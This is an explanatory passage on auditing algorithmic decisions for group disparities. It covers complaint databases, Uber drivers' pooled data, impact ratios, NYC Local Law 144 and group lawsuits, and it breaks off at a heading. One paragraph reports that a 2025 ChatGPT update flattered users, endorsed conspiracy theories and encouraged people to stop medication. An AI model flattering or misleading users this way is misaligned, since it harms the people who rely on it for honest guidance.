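The simulations assumed that refused applicants knew about the database and that enough of them would use it. In the earlier example of appeals to the housing company, 10 per cent of refused applicants in group A and 5 per cent in group B appealed. If they filed reports at those rates, the database would receive 320 from group A and 58 from group B. Group B would account for 15 per cent of reports and look safer than average. A low number of reports is therefore poor evidence that a rule is fair.

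Many people will not report because they don't know that software was involved. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had let software block drivers' accounts without telling them enough about it or making sure that a person reviewed the decisions properly. Drivers suspected of fraud, or with low passenger ratings, could lose access to the app. Still, 171 French drivers complained, probably because losing a job is hard to overlook. Their complaints led to an investigation of Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022 and, in August 2026, to a fine of €825 million. Uber has appealed (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

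A refused tenant is much less likely to suspect an algorithm. A form for reports about the housing company should therefore ask "Did this company refuse you a flat?" and leave the people running the database to find out why. It should also ask how long the applicant's credit history is, because the test can find only segments that the form records.

The reference population is a harder problem for outsiders. Suppose a tenants' charity receives reports from the refused applicants, 26.6 per cent of whom are in group B, but the company won't disclose who applied. The charity might use the make-up of the town's renters instead. Under the same company rule, group B would appear over-represented by a factor of 1.77 if it is 15 per cent of renters, but by a factor of only 1.06 if it is 25 per cent.

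Dai and colleagues assume that the shares are known, and treat estimating them as a standard statistical task. This is reasonable for mortgages, because a US regulator publishes data on applications. But even for vaccines they had to improvise, because official figures gave coverage by age and by sex but not for both combined. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) concludes that accurate monitoring of AI harms depends on better reporting of exposure, the number of people a system has dealt with. The housing company could meet that need by publishing the number of applicants in each group.

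Organised false reports can distort the result in either direction. Suppose one refused applicant in ten reports honestly, which gives 320 reports from group A and 116 from group B. Fifty false reports in group B's name would raise group B's apparent factor from 1.33 to 1.71. If the company's supporters sent 150 false reports in group A's name, group B's share would fall to just under 20 per cent and the apparent disparity would disappear. Asking for a copy of the refusal letter would stop most of this, but it would also deter some honest people, probably starting with those who have the least time.

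### Getting somebody to act on a pattern

A convincing pattern is of little use unless someone acts on it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in a follow-up, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (first posted in June 2025), that a reporting scheme needs three parts. People report their experiences of a particular system, somebody combines the reports over time, and whoever runs the scheme acts on certain findings. Dai, Raji and colleagues think many existing schemes collect reports but neglect the other two parts.

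Dai and colleagues mainly compare VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. They know of no enforcement or legislation resulting from insights in the database, although academics have found troubling patterns in it. Officials who monitor VAERS, by contrast, look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and investigate them. The Bureau's complaints could support the same kind of analysis, so the database's limited effect comes from how the Bureau chose to handle them.

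Public attention sometimes turns individual complaints into evidence of a wider problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it had begun to flatter them, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose long conversations with ChatGPT had fed spiritual delusions, but no comparably decisive response followed. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter had shown how widespread the flattery was, while Reddit's long personal stories looked like separate misfortunes. A simpler explanation, which they acknowledge, seems at least as good: OpenAI could fix the flattery by restoring the old model but had no such remedy for the delusions.

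Two projects that collected data for a specific purpose provide better support. FairFare, which gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped them organise and influenced legislation. Mozilla's RegretsReporter collected YouTube videos that people wished they had not watched. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly to the study but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

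What happens to the reports depends largely on who runs the scheme. If the software firm collects reports about its tenant-scoring model, it can change the model the same day, but it can also hide the results. The housing company could adjust its own threshold and press the supplier to fix the rest. A tenants' union can't change the model or the threshold, but it could publish the pattern or take it to a regulator or a court. It also has to raise money every year. Dai and colleagues point out that UberCheats, a browser extension praised for helping drivers check their pay, no longer exists.

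The law could require companies or regulators to look for patterns, but much of it deals with one incident at a time. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. The EU's AI Act recognises that harm can spread at scale but does not set out how to detect a pattern. Such a duty is possible, since rules supplementing the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already require banks and other financial firms to group computer failures that share a root cause. A comparable rule for automated decisions would require the housing company to count all complaints involving its threshold together.

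### Uber drivers pool their data

Complaints contain only what people know about their own treatment. The company knows more, and data protection law in the UK and the EU entitles people to a copy of the personal data the company holds about them. Unlike freedom-of-information laws, this right covers private companies. Several hundred people's files can reveal a good deal about a rule, even though a single file may reveal little.

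In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this right to study how Uber pays its drivers. Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare in the UK, most recently 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking. A driver who suspected that Uber was taking a larger share had no good way to check.

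The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes data requests on drivers' behalf. 258 drivers volunteered their files, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data came as 40 to 45 files with no common trip number, so the researchers matched fares to payments by their times. They also met 15 drivers to decide what to measure. These drivers wanted to count time spent waiting for a job as work, as an employment tribunal had done but Uber did not.

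For 114 of the drivers, the files covered the year before dynamic pricing and the year after it. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, counting waiting time. Ninety-three earned less per hour, and 21 earned more. In most months since 2023, drivers in the study had spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

Uber had maintained that its average share of fares was stable, and the data confirmed that the mean was still 25 per cent. But the median had risen to 29 per cent, and on some trips Uber took more than half. It took its largest shares from the most expensive journeys and made a loss on some others, which kept the mean down. After paying the driver, but before its other costs, Uber was left with £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on a trip, up from £8.47 before the change. No driver could have found this pattern in a payslip or in Uber's average.

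The study may not represent all of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, because those who ask for their data may be the ones with grievances. The sample was also somewhat younger than the private-hire workforce. Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed as well. They also depended on what Uber chose to put in the files. For a year from February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare no longer contained it, so they could not calculate Uber's share for that period.

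The findings gave drivers evidence to take to court. In November 2025, Worker Info Exchange sent Uber a formal letter demanding that it stop using AI-driven dynamic pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's invitation *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). A related foundation then filed a collective action in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Richardson's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports that the foundation puts British drivers' average loss at £5,300 a year. Part of the claim is that Uber unlawfully trained the algorithm on drivers' past data. Uber rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

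Applicants to the housing company could pool their files in the same way. If the files included scores, a few hundred would probably be enough to reveal the threshold, since the company would have refused everyone below 600. They might also show how many points the model takes off for a short credit history. Pass rates would be harder to establish because each applicant has only one result, whereas an Uber driver's file covers thousands of trips, good and bad. The pool would need plenty of successful applicants too, but they already have their flats and little reason to join, so the company's own records are the best source of pass rates for groups A and B.

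## Auditing outcomes by group

An auditor who has the housing company's records can count how many people passed in each group without waiting for complaints. The count includes people who never suspected that software had scored them. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but the result depends heavily on what she decides to count.

### Setting up the count

The auditor starts by choosing which decision point to measure. The model's score rules out some applicants, and staff then decide which of the rest may view a flat. Suppose staff invite 85 per cent of the successful applicants in group A and 70 per cent of those in group B. That leaves 51 per cent of group A's original applicants and 29 per cent of group B's. An audit of the model alone would miss what the staff added to the gap, and an audit of the whole process would not show how much of it came from the model, so she should measure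 both stages.

The audit population should be everyone to whom one version of the rule was applied. If a company raised its threshold from 560 to 600 in June, a pass rate for the whole year would combine results from both thresholds and wouldn't show the pass rate under either one.

The groups are usually those that discrimination law protects, and the auditor should also look at combinations of them. Suppose groups A and B are each half women. In group A, 60 per cent of both sexes pass, but in group B, 52 per cent of men and only 32 per cent of women do. Among all applicants, 58 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women pass, which looks nearly even, although women in group B pass at little more than half the rate of men or women in group A.

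The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group. For group B it is 0.42 divided by 0.60, or 0.70. Comparing refusal rates can give a very different result. If 98 per cent of one group and 92 per cent of another pass, the impact ratio is 0.94, which is close to parity, but the company refuses the second group four times as often.

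An auditor can do none of this without knowing who belongs to which group. The simplest way to find out is to ask applicants on a separate form that is withheld from the model, but many people leave such forms blank. Some companies have never asked, and American employers may soon have less reason to. The EEOC (2026), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, proposed in July to abolish the reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex. Those reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they could not replace an audit, but employers that no longer have to file them may stop collecting the information at all.

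The alternative is to guess each person's group from their surname and address, as analysts of American lending often do. Wrong guesses can raise or lower the impact ratio. If the guesses put 600 members of each group into the other, regardless of who passed, the measured pass rates become about 59 and 47 per cent, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81 even though the company's decisions have not changed. But errors based on addresses may be related to who passed. If only 180 of the 600 people wrongly moved out of group A had passed, perhaps because they live in poorer areas, and 330 of the 600 moved out of group B had passed, the ratio would fall to 0.56. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) found that assigning people to groups in this way generally exaggerated disparities in mortgage data.

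### The four-fifths guideline

The difference between 0.70 and 0.81 matters because American agencies adopted a threshold of 0.80 in 1978. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's ratio of 0.70 is below this threshold. To reach 0.80, the company would have had to accept another 120 members of Group B, which would still have left 240 excess refusals.

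The four-fifths rule guides agencies on hiring and promotion. It is not a legal pass mark, though many people treat it as one, and it does not bind a landlord. Even for employers, under the same guidance, a smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one can be disregarded if it rests on small numbers. British and EU law have no equivalent figure. Courts there consider whether a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether the rule is justified.

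A low ratio is also not enough to win a claim. Under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, the claimant must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

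The Trump administration is trying to narrow disparate-impact liability. Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* describes an internal memorandum in which the EEOC told staff to close most such investigations by 30 September 2025. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact may properly be used only to detect probable intentional discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations.

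The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw its disparate impact guidance and has sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's timetable projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared. Workers can still sue, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion does not have the force of law, although employers will probably borrow its arguments.

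One of those arguments is against auditing itself. The Office of Legal Counsel observes that an employer often cannot know whether a test has an adverse impact until it studies the results by race, and objects that this brings race into the assessment of nearly every employment practice. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination. An employer that runs an audit may therefore be sued whether it ignores the result or acts on it.

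This difficulty is real and extends beyond throwing out results. Under the opinion, even a change that treats everyone alike is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts applied that reasoning to housing, the company would be legally safer changing its prediction target for business reasons. It has such a reason, because predicting only unpaid rent would also leave it with fewer tenants who never pay. The argument is a much weaker reason not to examine outcomes by group, because someone has to compile the statistics that, under the same opinion, can help prove intentional discrimination.

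### When the numbers are small

A ratio alone doesn't show how much of the difference between groups is due to chance. Suppose a smaller landlord uses the same software on 100 applicants and accepts 48 of 80 in group A and 8 of 20 in group B. The rates are 60 and 40 per cent and the impact ratio is 0.67, which looks worse than the housing company's. Accepting just two more people from group B would have raised the ratio to 0.83.

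The standard test compares the gap between the two rates with the gap that chance alone would typically produce. The overall acceptance rate is 56 per cent, so the calculation is:

z = (0.60 − 0.40) ÷ √(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/80 + 1/20)) = 0.20 ÷ 0.124 ≈ 1.6

By convention, a result is significant at the 5 per cent level if z is above 1.96, so the landlord's result is not significant. A gap at least this large would turn up in about one sample in nine even if the rule treated both groups alike. The data are compatible with a true ratio from about 0.38 to 1.17. A sample of 100 applicants is too small to show whether the landlord's rule treats the groups differently, and the rule may well be worse than the housing company's. The same rates among 150 applicants would just reach significance. For the housing company, z is about 14.5 and the true ratio probably lies between 0.66 and 0.74.

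With large numbers of applicants, by contrast, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the housing company accepted 60 per cent of group A and 57 per cent of group B, z would be 2.4, which is significant, but the impact ratio would be 0.95 and hardly anyone would call the difference serious. An auditor should therefore report the ratio, the range of uncertainty and the number of people affected, because a court or regulator may care about any of them.

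Small samples are the biggest problem for combinations of groups, where serious disparities may also go unnoticed. A firm with 300 applicants may have only four who are women, over 50 and from a particular minority. Pooling data from several years helps if the rule has stayed the same. Pooling data from several companies also gives a larger sample, but has a drawback discussed below.

### What pass rates leave out

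Two groups can pass at different rates because the model makes more mistakes about one of them, or because the groups really differ in the outcome it predicts. To tell which, the auditor needs to know who would have paid on time. The housing company knows this for the 10,000 earlier tenants on whom it could have tested its rule, of whom 5,840 paid on time. Suppose 4,880 of those 5,840 were in group A and 960 in group B, and that a threshold of 600 would have refused 400 (8 per cent) of those in group A and 200 (21 per cent) of those in group B.

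A model that made no mistakes would accept everyone who pays on time and no one else. It would therefore accept 61 per cent of group A and 48 per cent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.79, which is still below four-fifths. Predicting this target more accurately can remove only part of the disparity, which strongly suggests that the auditor should examine the target itself.

An auditor cannot require every measure to be equal across groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if two groups have different rates of an outcome, an imperfect score cannot both be calibrated within each group and give the groups the same average scores among people who have the outcome and among people who don't. Someone has to decide which inequality matters more for the decision being audited.

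A company can also improve its impact ratio by lowering the threshold, without improving the model. For the earlier tenants, the ratio is 0.60 at a threshold of 640, 0.70 at 600 and 0.76 at 560. If the company would accept 80 per cent of group A and 65 per cent of group B at 520, the ratio would be 0.81, which satisfies the guideline. Group B would still have 300 excess refusals, and the model would still treat a week's delay as non-payment. Keeping the threshold at 600 and predicting only unpaid rent gives a ratio of 0.92, with 100 excess refusals. An auditor who reports results at several thresholds, as well as the current one, can show both how the rule works today and whether the company is relying on a lenient cut-off to hide a poor model.

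Some harmed segments do not match any protected group. Suppose 1,500 of this year's applicants have less than two years of credit history, and 30 per cent of them pass, compared with 61 per cent of everyone else. Their ratio is 0.49, much worse than group B's, but an audit by race and sex would not reveal it. An auditor who has the model's inputs can search them for segments with unusually low pass rates, using the same corrections for repeated testing that a complaints database needs. Discrimination law may give these applicants no claim, since a landlord is generally free to prefer long credit histories, but the company should still have to explain why the rule passes so few of them.

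### A hospital algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known audit to trace a disparity to its cause examined software used by American hospitals. Many hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial product at a large teaching hospital. The industry estimated that such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

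"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a hospital that used an algorithm's risk scores to select patients for extra care. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients with the same score had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to be put forward.

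The algorithm did not use race, and it was good at predicting how much each patient's care would cost, as its makers had intended. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust of doctors kept some Black patients from getting care. The algorithm used health costs as a proxy for health needs, and an auditor who checked only the accuracy of its cost predictions would have found little wrong.

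Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of patients put forward automatically would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. To test whether the choice of target caused the disparity, they trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of target therefore made a large difference, though it may not explain the whole disparity.

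The researchers told the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. New York State's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the software, and told it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

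The researchers had the scores, the target, and detailed records of what later happened to each patient. Few auditors have such access. With equivalent data, a housing auditor could trace most of group B's excess refusals to the target.

An auditor's report should give the number of applicants and acceptances in each group, so that anybody can check the ratios. A reader given only a ratio and a favourable verdict cannot tell whether the auditor looked at 10,000 people or 100. The report should also state the model version, the threshold, the number of people whose group is unknown, and what the company would not let the auditor see.

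### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public, and candidates have received notice. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

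An independent auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer posts a summary on its website with the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, and the source of the data. The auditor may leave out of the ratios any category with less than 2 per cent of the people in the data. The audit does not cover age or disability, and the city does not allow auditors to guess anyone's race or sex.

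Many hiring tools produce a score rather than a yes or no. For these, the auditor under the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 500 from each of two groups, and exactly half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio of the two shares is 1.00. But hardly any employer uses the median as its cutoff. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of those come from one group, the ratio for getting an interview is 0.25.

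The auditor also has a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, and that they largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) drew on published audits while building a compliance tool for their own firm. They list data reliability and the range of demographic groups among the problems other cities should address before copying the law.

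The law's biggest gap is in who has to comply. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other criteria may therefore need no audit, even if they seldom read past the first page of the tool's ranking. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and does not have to tell anyone what it decided.

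An employer also has a reason to interpret the law's scope narrowly, since a poor ratio on its website could help a rejected candidate sue. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research by Groves and colleagues showing that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required postings and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer with no posted audit might be hiding its use of a tool, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might not use one.

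Candidates can do little with the notices. The city's rules do not require an employer to provide an alternative selection process, although DLA Piper describes a right to opt out by requesting one.

### What the Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The city department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

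The comparison reflects badly on the department, but it does not give a violation rate for New York employers. All 32 companies came from lists of firms that had published something, and these firms are presumably more conscientious than those that had published nothing.

The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, to complain about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of these test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a perfect phone service would not have produced many complaints, because rejected candidates can seldom tell whether an employer used a tool or whether the tool met the legal definition.

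The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, more help from the city's technology office, and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had reported. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

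WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more money and staff, a new division for research and analytics, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, but most of the initiatives it describes concern prices and subscriptions. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The study may produce better evidence, but it does not close the gap in the definition.

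From 1 January 2026, Illinois's amended Human Rights Act requires notice and prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). It does not require an audit that would reveal such discrimination. New York City requires an audit but sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.30 complies with Local Law 144. The employer may still be breaking other laws, but someone else would have to pursue that.

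### Leaving some cases to people

An audit of pass rates compares groups under the same rule, but it does not show what would have happened without the software. Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking to fill this gap. When an agency introduces a system, it sets aside a random share of cases for staff to decide in the old way, and keeps comparing the two sets of results. Officials, judges and the public could then see where the software decides differently from staff without understanding its code.

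Suppose the housing company sends 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants to staff who never see the score. Because it chooses them at random, about 800 come from group A and 200 from group B, and they should resemble the other 9,000. If staff accept 60 per cent of group A and 52 per cent of group B, the software is refusing ten more people in every hundred from group B than staff would. A difference of that size would be statistically significant, but it would not be if the company set aside only 200 applicants, about 40 of them from group B. A small benchmark costs little but may reveal only very large differences.

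The method also gives the company evidence it would otherwise never have. Staff will accept some people who would have scored below 600, and after a year the company will know whether they paid their rent. Similarly, ICE could have measured the effect of the 2017 change directly if some officers had continued to decide randomly chosen cases without the program's recommendation.

Human decisions are an imperfect standard, however. If the company's staff were already prejudiced against group B, the software might look harmless because it was no worse. Staff also get out of practice once software handles nine cases in ten, and may start to imitate what they think it would have done. Engstrom and Ho's proposal shows what automation changed. The agency must still compare that with what the law requires.

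Some applicants will object to a lottery that decides whether a person or a program judges them. The objection has some merit when one method is known to be better. Until the agency knows this, using the program for a random share of applicants seems easier to defend than using an untested system for everybody.

### Who audits, and what they can see

The company being audited usually hires the auditor. New York City's rules disqualify an auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. But the employer or supplier still chooses and pays the auditor. This gives auditors a reason to interpret vague rules generously and avoid reporting bad news, since they may otherwise lose next year's contract. A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors itself, or by repeating a sample of audits from the original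 data, much as the Comptroller's staff rechecked the department's 32 companies.

Some auditors do more than Local Law 144 requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) presents criteria, developed for that law, that add checks on a company's governance and risk assessment to the analysis of disparate impact. The paper considers a purely mathematical view of bias insufficient. That is sensible, since nobody can tell from a ratio who set the threshold. But a thorough auditor costs more, and a company that wants only a summary for its website can hire a less thorough one.

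Suppliers often commission one audit for all their customers. The city allows an employer to rely on an audit that includes other employers' data if the employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling gives larger samples, but it can hide one customer's harsh rule. Suppose the software firm combines the housing company's results with those of nine landlords of the same size who set their thresholds at 520. Together, the ten accept 78 per cent of group A and 62.7 per cent of group B, which gives a pooled impact ratio of 0.80. The housing company could then advertise a tool that satisfies the four-fifths guideline, even though its own ratio is 0.70.

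An auditor's access determines which faults she can find. She can calculate ratios from a table of results supplied by the company, but she has to trust that nobody left out unfavorable months. She can check for omissions if she can take the records directly from the company's system. To find the cause of a disparity, she also needs to rerun the model, see how its makers defined the target, and learn what happened to the people it accepted.

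Outsiders can sometimes test a system without its operator's cooperation by submitting the same application under different names. This works well if the system reacts to names, as a language model reading CVs might. But the housing company's model is never given an applicant's group, so identical applications would get identical scores, and the test would suggest that the company treats both groups alike.

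Even an independent auditor with full access cannot change the rule. She can tell the housing company that its target causes most of the disparity, but she cannot make it adopt another target, cannot search for a less harmful rule for it, and cannot reopen the 1,160 refusals. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm chose to work with the researchers who had criticised it, but their study could not give a place to the patients already passed over because of their old scores. Under Local Law 144, the city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day for having no valid audit, but none of that money goes to the candidates the tool rejected. They would have to sue, and the published ratios might be some of their first evidence.

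## Bringing a class or collective action

The woman who scored 585 would probably lose if she sued alone, because she could not show that her refusal was one of the 360 excess ones. In a group lawsuit, she and the others can ask whether the company's rule unlawfully burdens group B, a question that has the same answer for all of them. They also share the cost, so an expert who charges £50,000 to test the model would cost each of the 1,160 people refused about £43.

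American law offers two main procedures, the class action and the collective action. In both, a judge must decide that the group members' claims are alike enough to hear together, which is called certification.

| | Class action | Collective action |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claims | Housing, consumer law, and race, sex or disability discrimination at work | Unpaid wages, equal pay and age discrimination under federal law |
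| Who is included | Everyone who fits the definition, though members can opt out of a damages class | Only people who file a written consent |
| What members must share | A common question; for damages, common questions must outweigh individual ones | A similar position on a point that matters to the case |
| When the judge decides | Usually once, after both sides have gathered evidence | Often twice: an easy test before notices go out, and a stricter one later |
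| Whom a defeat binds | The whole class | Only those who joined |

The judge in a class action must also find that there are too many members to join individually, that the named plaintiffs have typical claims, and that they and their lawyers will represent the others adequately. If the class wants only an order changing the rule, members usually can't opt out, since a new rule would apply to all of them.

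Damages are harder to get. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and had marked thousands of innocent people as possible matches. It had applied the same matching rule to all 8,185 class members, but the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the false label, because the rest had not suffered a concrete harm.

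### From a refusal letter to a trial

Group B's lawyers would begin by defining the class, for example as "everyone in group B whom the company refused this year for scoring below 600". The company's records would show who belongs. The lawyers could not define it as "everyone the company wrongly refused", because nobody would know who belonged until the case was over. The complaint should also challenge the target, which causes most of the disparity.

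The lawyers must then allege enough facts to make harm to the group plausible. They have not yet seen the company's records, so they depend on pooled reports, published audits and any details in the refusal letters. If the judge allows the case to proceed, it enters discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other. The lawyers would ask for every applicant's score, group and result, the date of each change to the threshold, and any tests of other targets. In a class action they need much of this before certification, because the judge will want to see that the same evidence can decide the claim for everyone.

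At trial, their expert would present the impact ratio of 0.70 and show that chance could not explain it. The company would reply that it has a legitimate interest in tenants who pay on time. The plaintiffs' lawyers could then propose the model that predicts only unpaid rent as a less harmful alternative. All these arguments concern the rule, so the court needs to hear them only once.

Employers accused of age discrimination have an easier defence. Under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and they don't have to adopt a less harmful alternative.

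### Wal-Mart's managers

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), lawyers tried to bring a class action for about 1.5 million current and former female employees of Wal-Mart, alleging discrimination in pay and promotion. The company left these decisions largely to local managers. The Supreme Court held that the women could not sue as a class because the question of why each had lost out had no common answer. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that they needed "some glue" to hold the managers' reasons together.

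The housing company would be in a similar position if 200 local managers decided applications instead of software. Suppose each manager sees 40 people from group A and accepts 24 of them, and also sees 10 people from group B. For group B, 140 managers accept 6 of the 10, the same rate as for group A, and the other 60 accept nobody. Group B's pass rate is 42 per cent, the same as under the model. But of the 1,160 people refused from group B, 560 had a manager who accepted both groups at the same rate and 600 had a manager who accepted nobody from group B, so a trial about one manager would reveal little about the next.

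Four justices disagreed with the majority on this point. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought that a policy of letting managers use their own judgment could itself be discriminatory, since managers may have biases they are unaware of. The majority accepted that a class could challenge a biased test given to every applicant, and a scoring model is much more like such a test than like 200 managers deciding separately. A company that replaces its managers' decisions with a single model may therefore be easier to sue, even if the change removes 60 prejudiced decision-makers.

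### Software can unite a class or break it up

When one system replaces many decision-makers, its faults affect everybody in the same way. Plaintiffs have relied on this in lawsuits over rental pricing, consumer lending and home insurance. But AI also makes it easy to treat every customer differently, which can make a class action harder.

Suppose the housing company wrongly says on its website that deposits are non-refundable. Everyone who visits the page reads the same sentence, so a court can decide once whether it was misleading. If the company replaces the page with a chatbot, the chatbot may tell 3,000 applicants the truth, give 500 the false answer, and give the rest answers that depend on how they asked. Each applicant may then have to show what the chatbot told her and whether she relied on it, in which case the court would have to decide thousands of claims individually instead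 of as a class.

Personalisation threatens a class action mainly when members were treated differently and each has to prove how. It matters less if the complaint is that a chatbot steers group B towards worse flats, because claimants can use statistics to prove that for the whole group.

Legislators have some control over what people must prove, for example by shifting liability to the firm that built the system. Landlords may use the same tenant-scoring model in different ways, but the software firm made the same design choices for all of them. But the firm might then have to pay for a landlord's bad decision, and landlords might take less care.

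The other option is to require less proof of causation. A law could make a company liable to every applicant it assessed with a model that fails a required test, whether or not the applicant would have been accepted under a better one. All 10,000 applicants would then have the same claim, including the 5,640 whom the company accepted. That might deter companies from using bad models, but it would pay many people who had lost nothing. After *TransUnion*, a federal court might refuse to hear their claims. Neither option helps a class if only officials can enforce the law, as with the duties in Colorado's new Act.

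### Idaho's disability budgets

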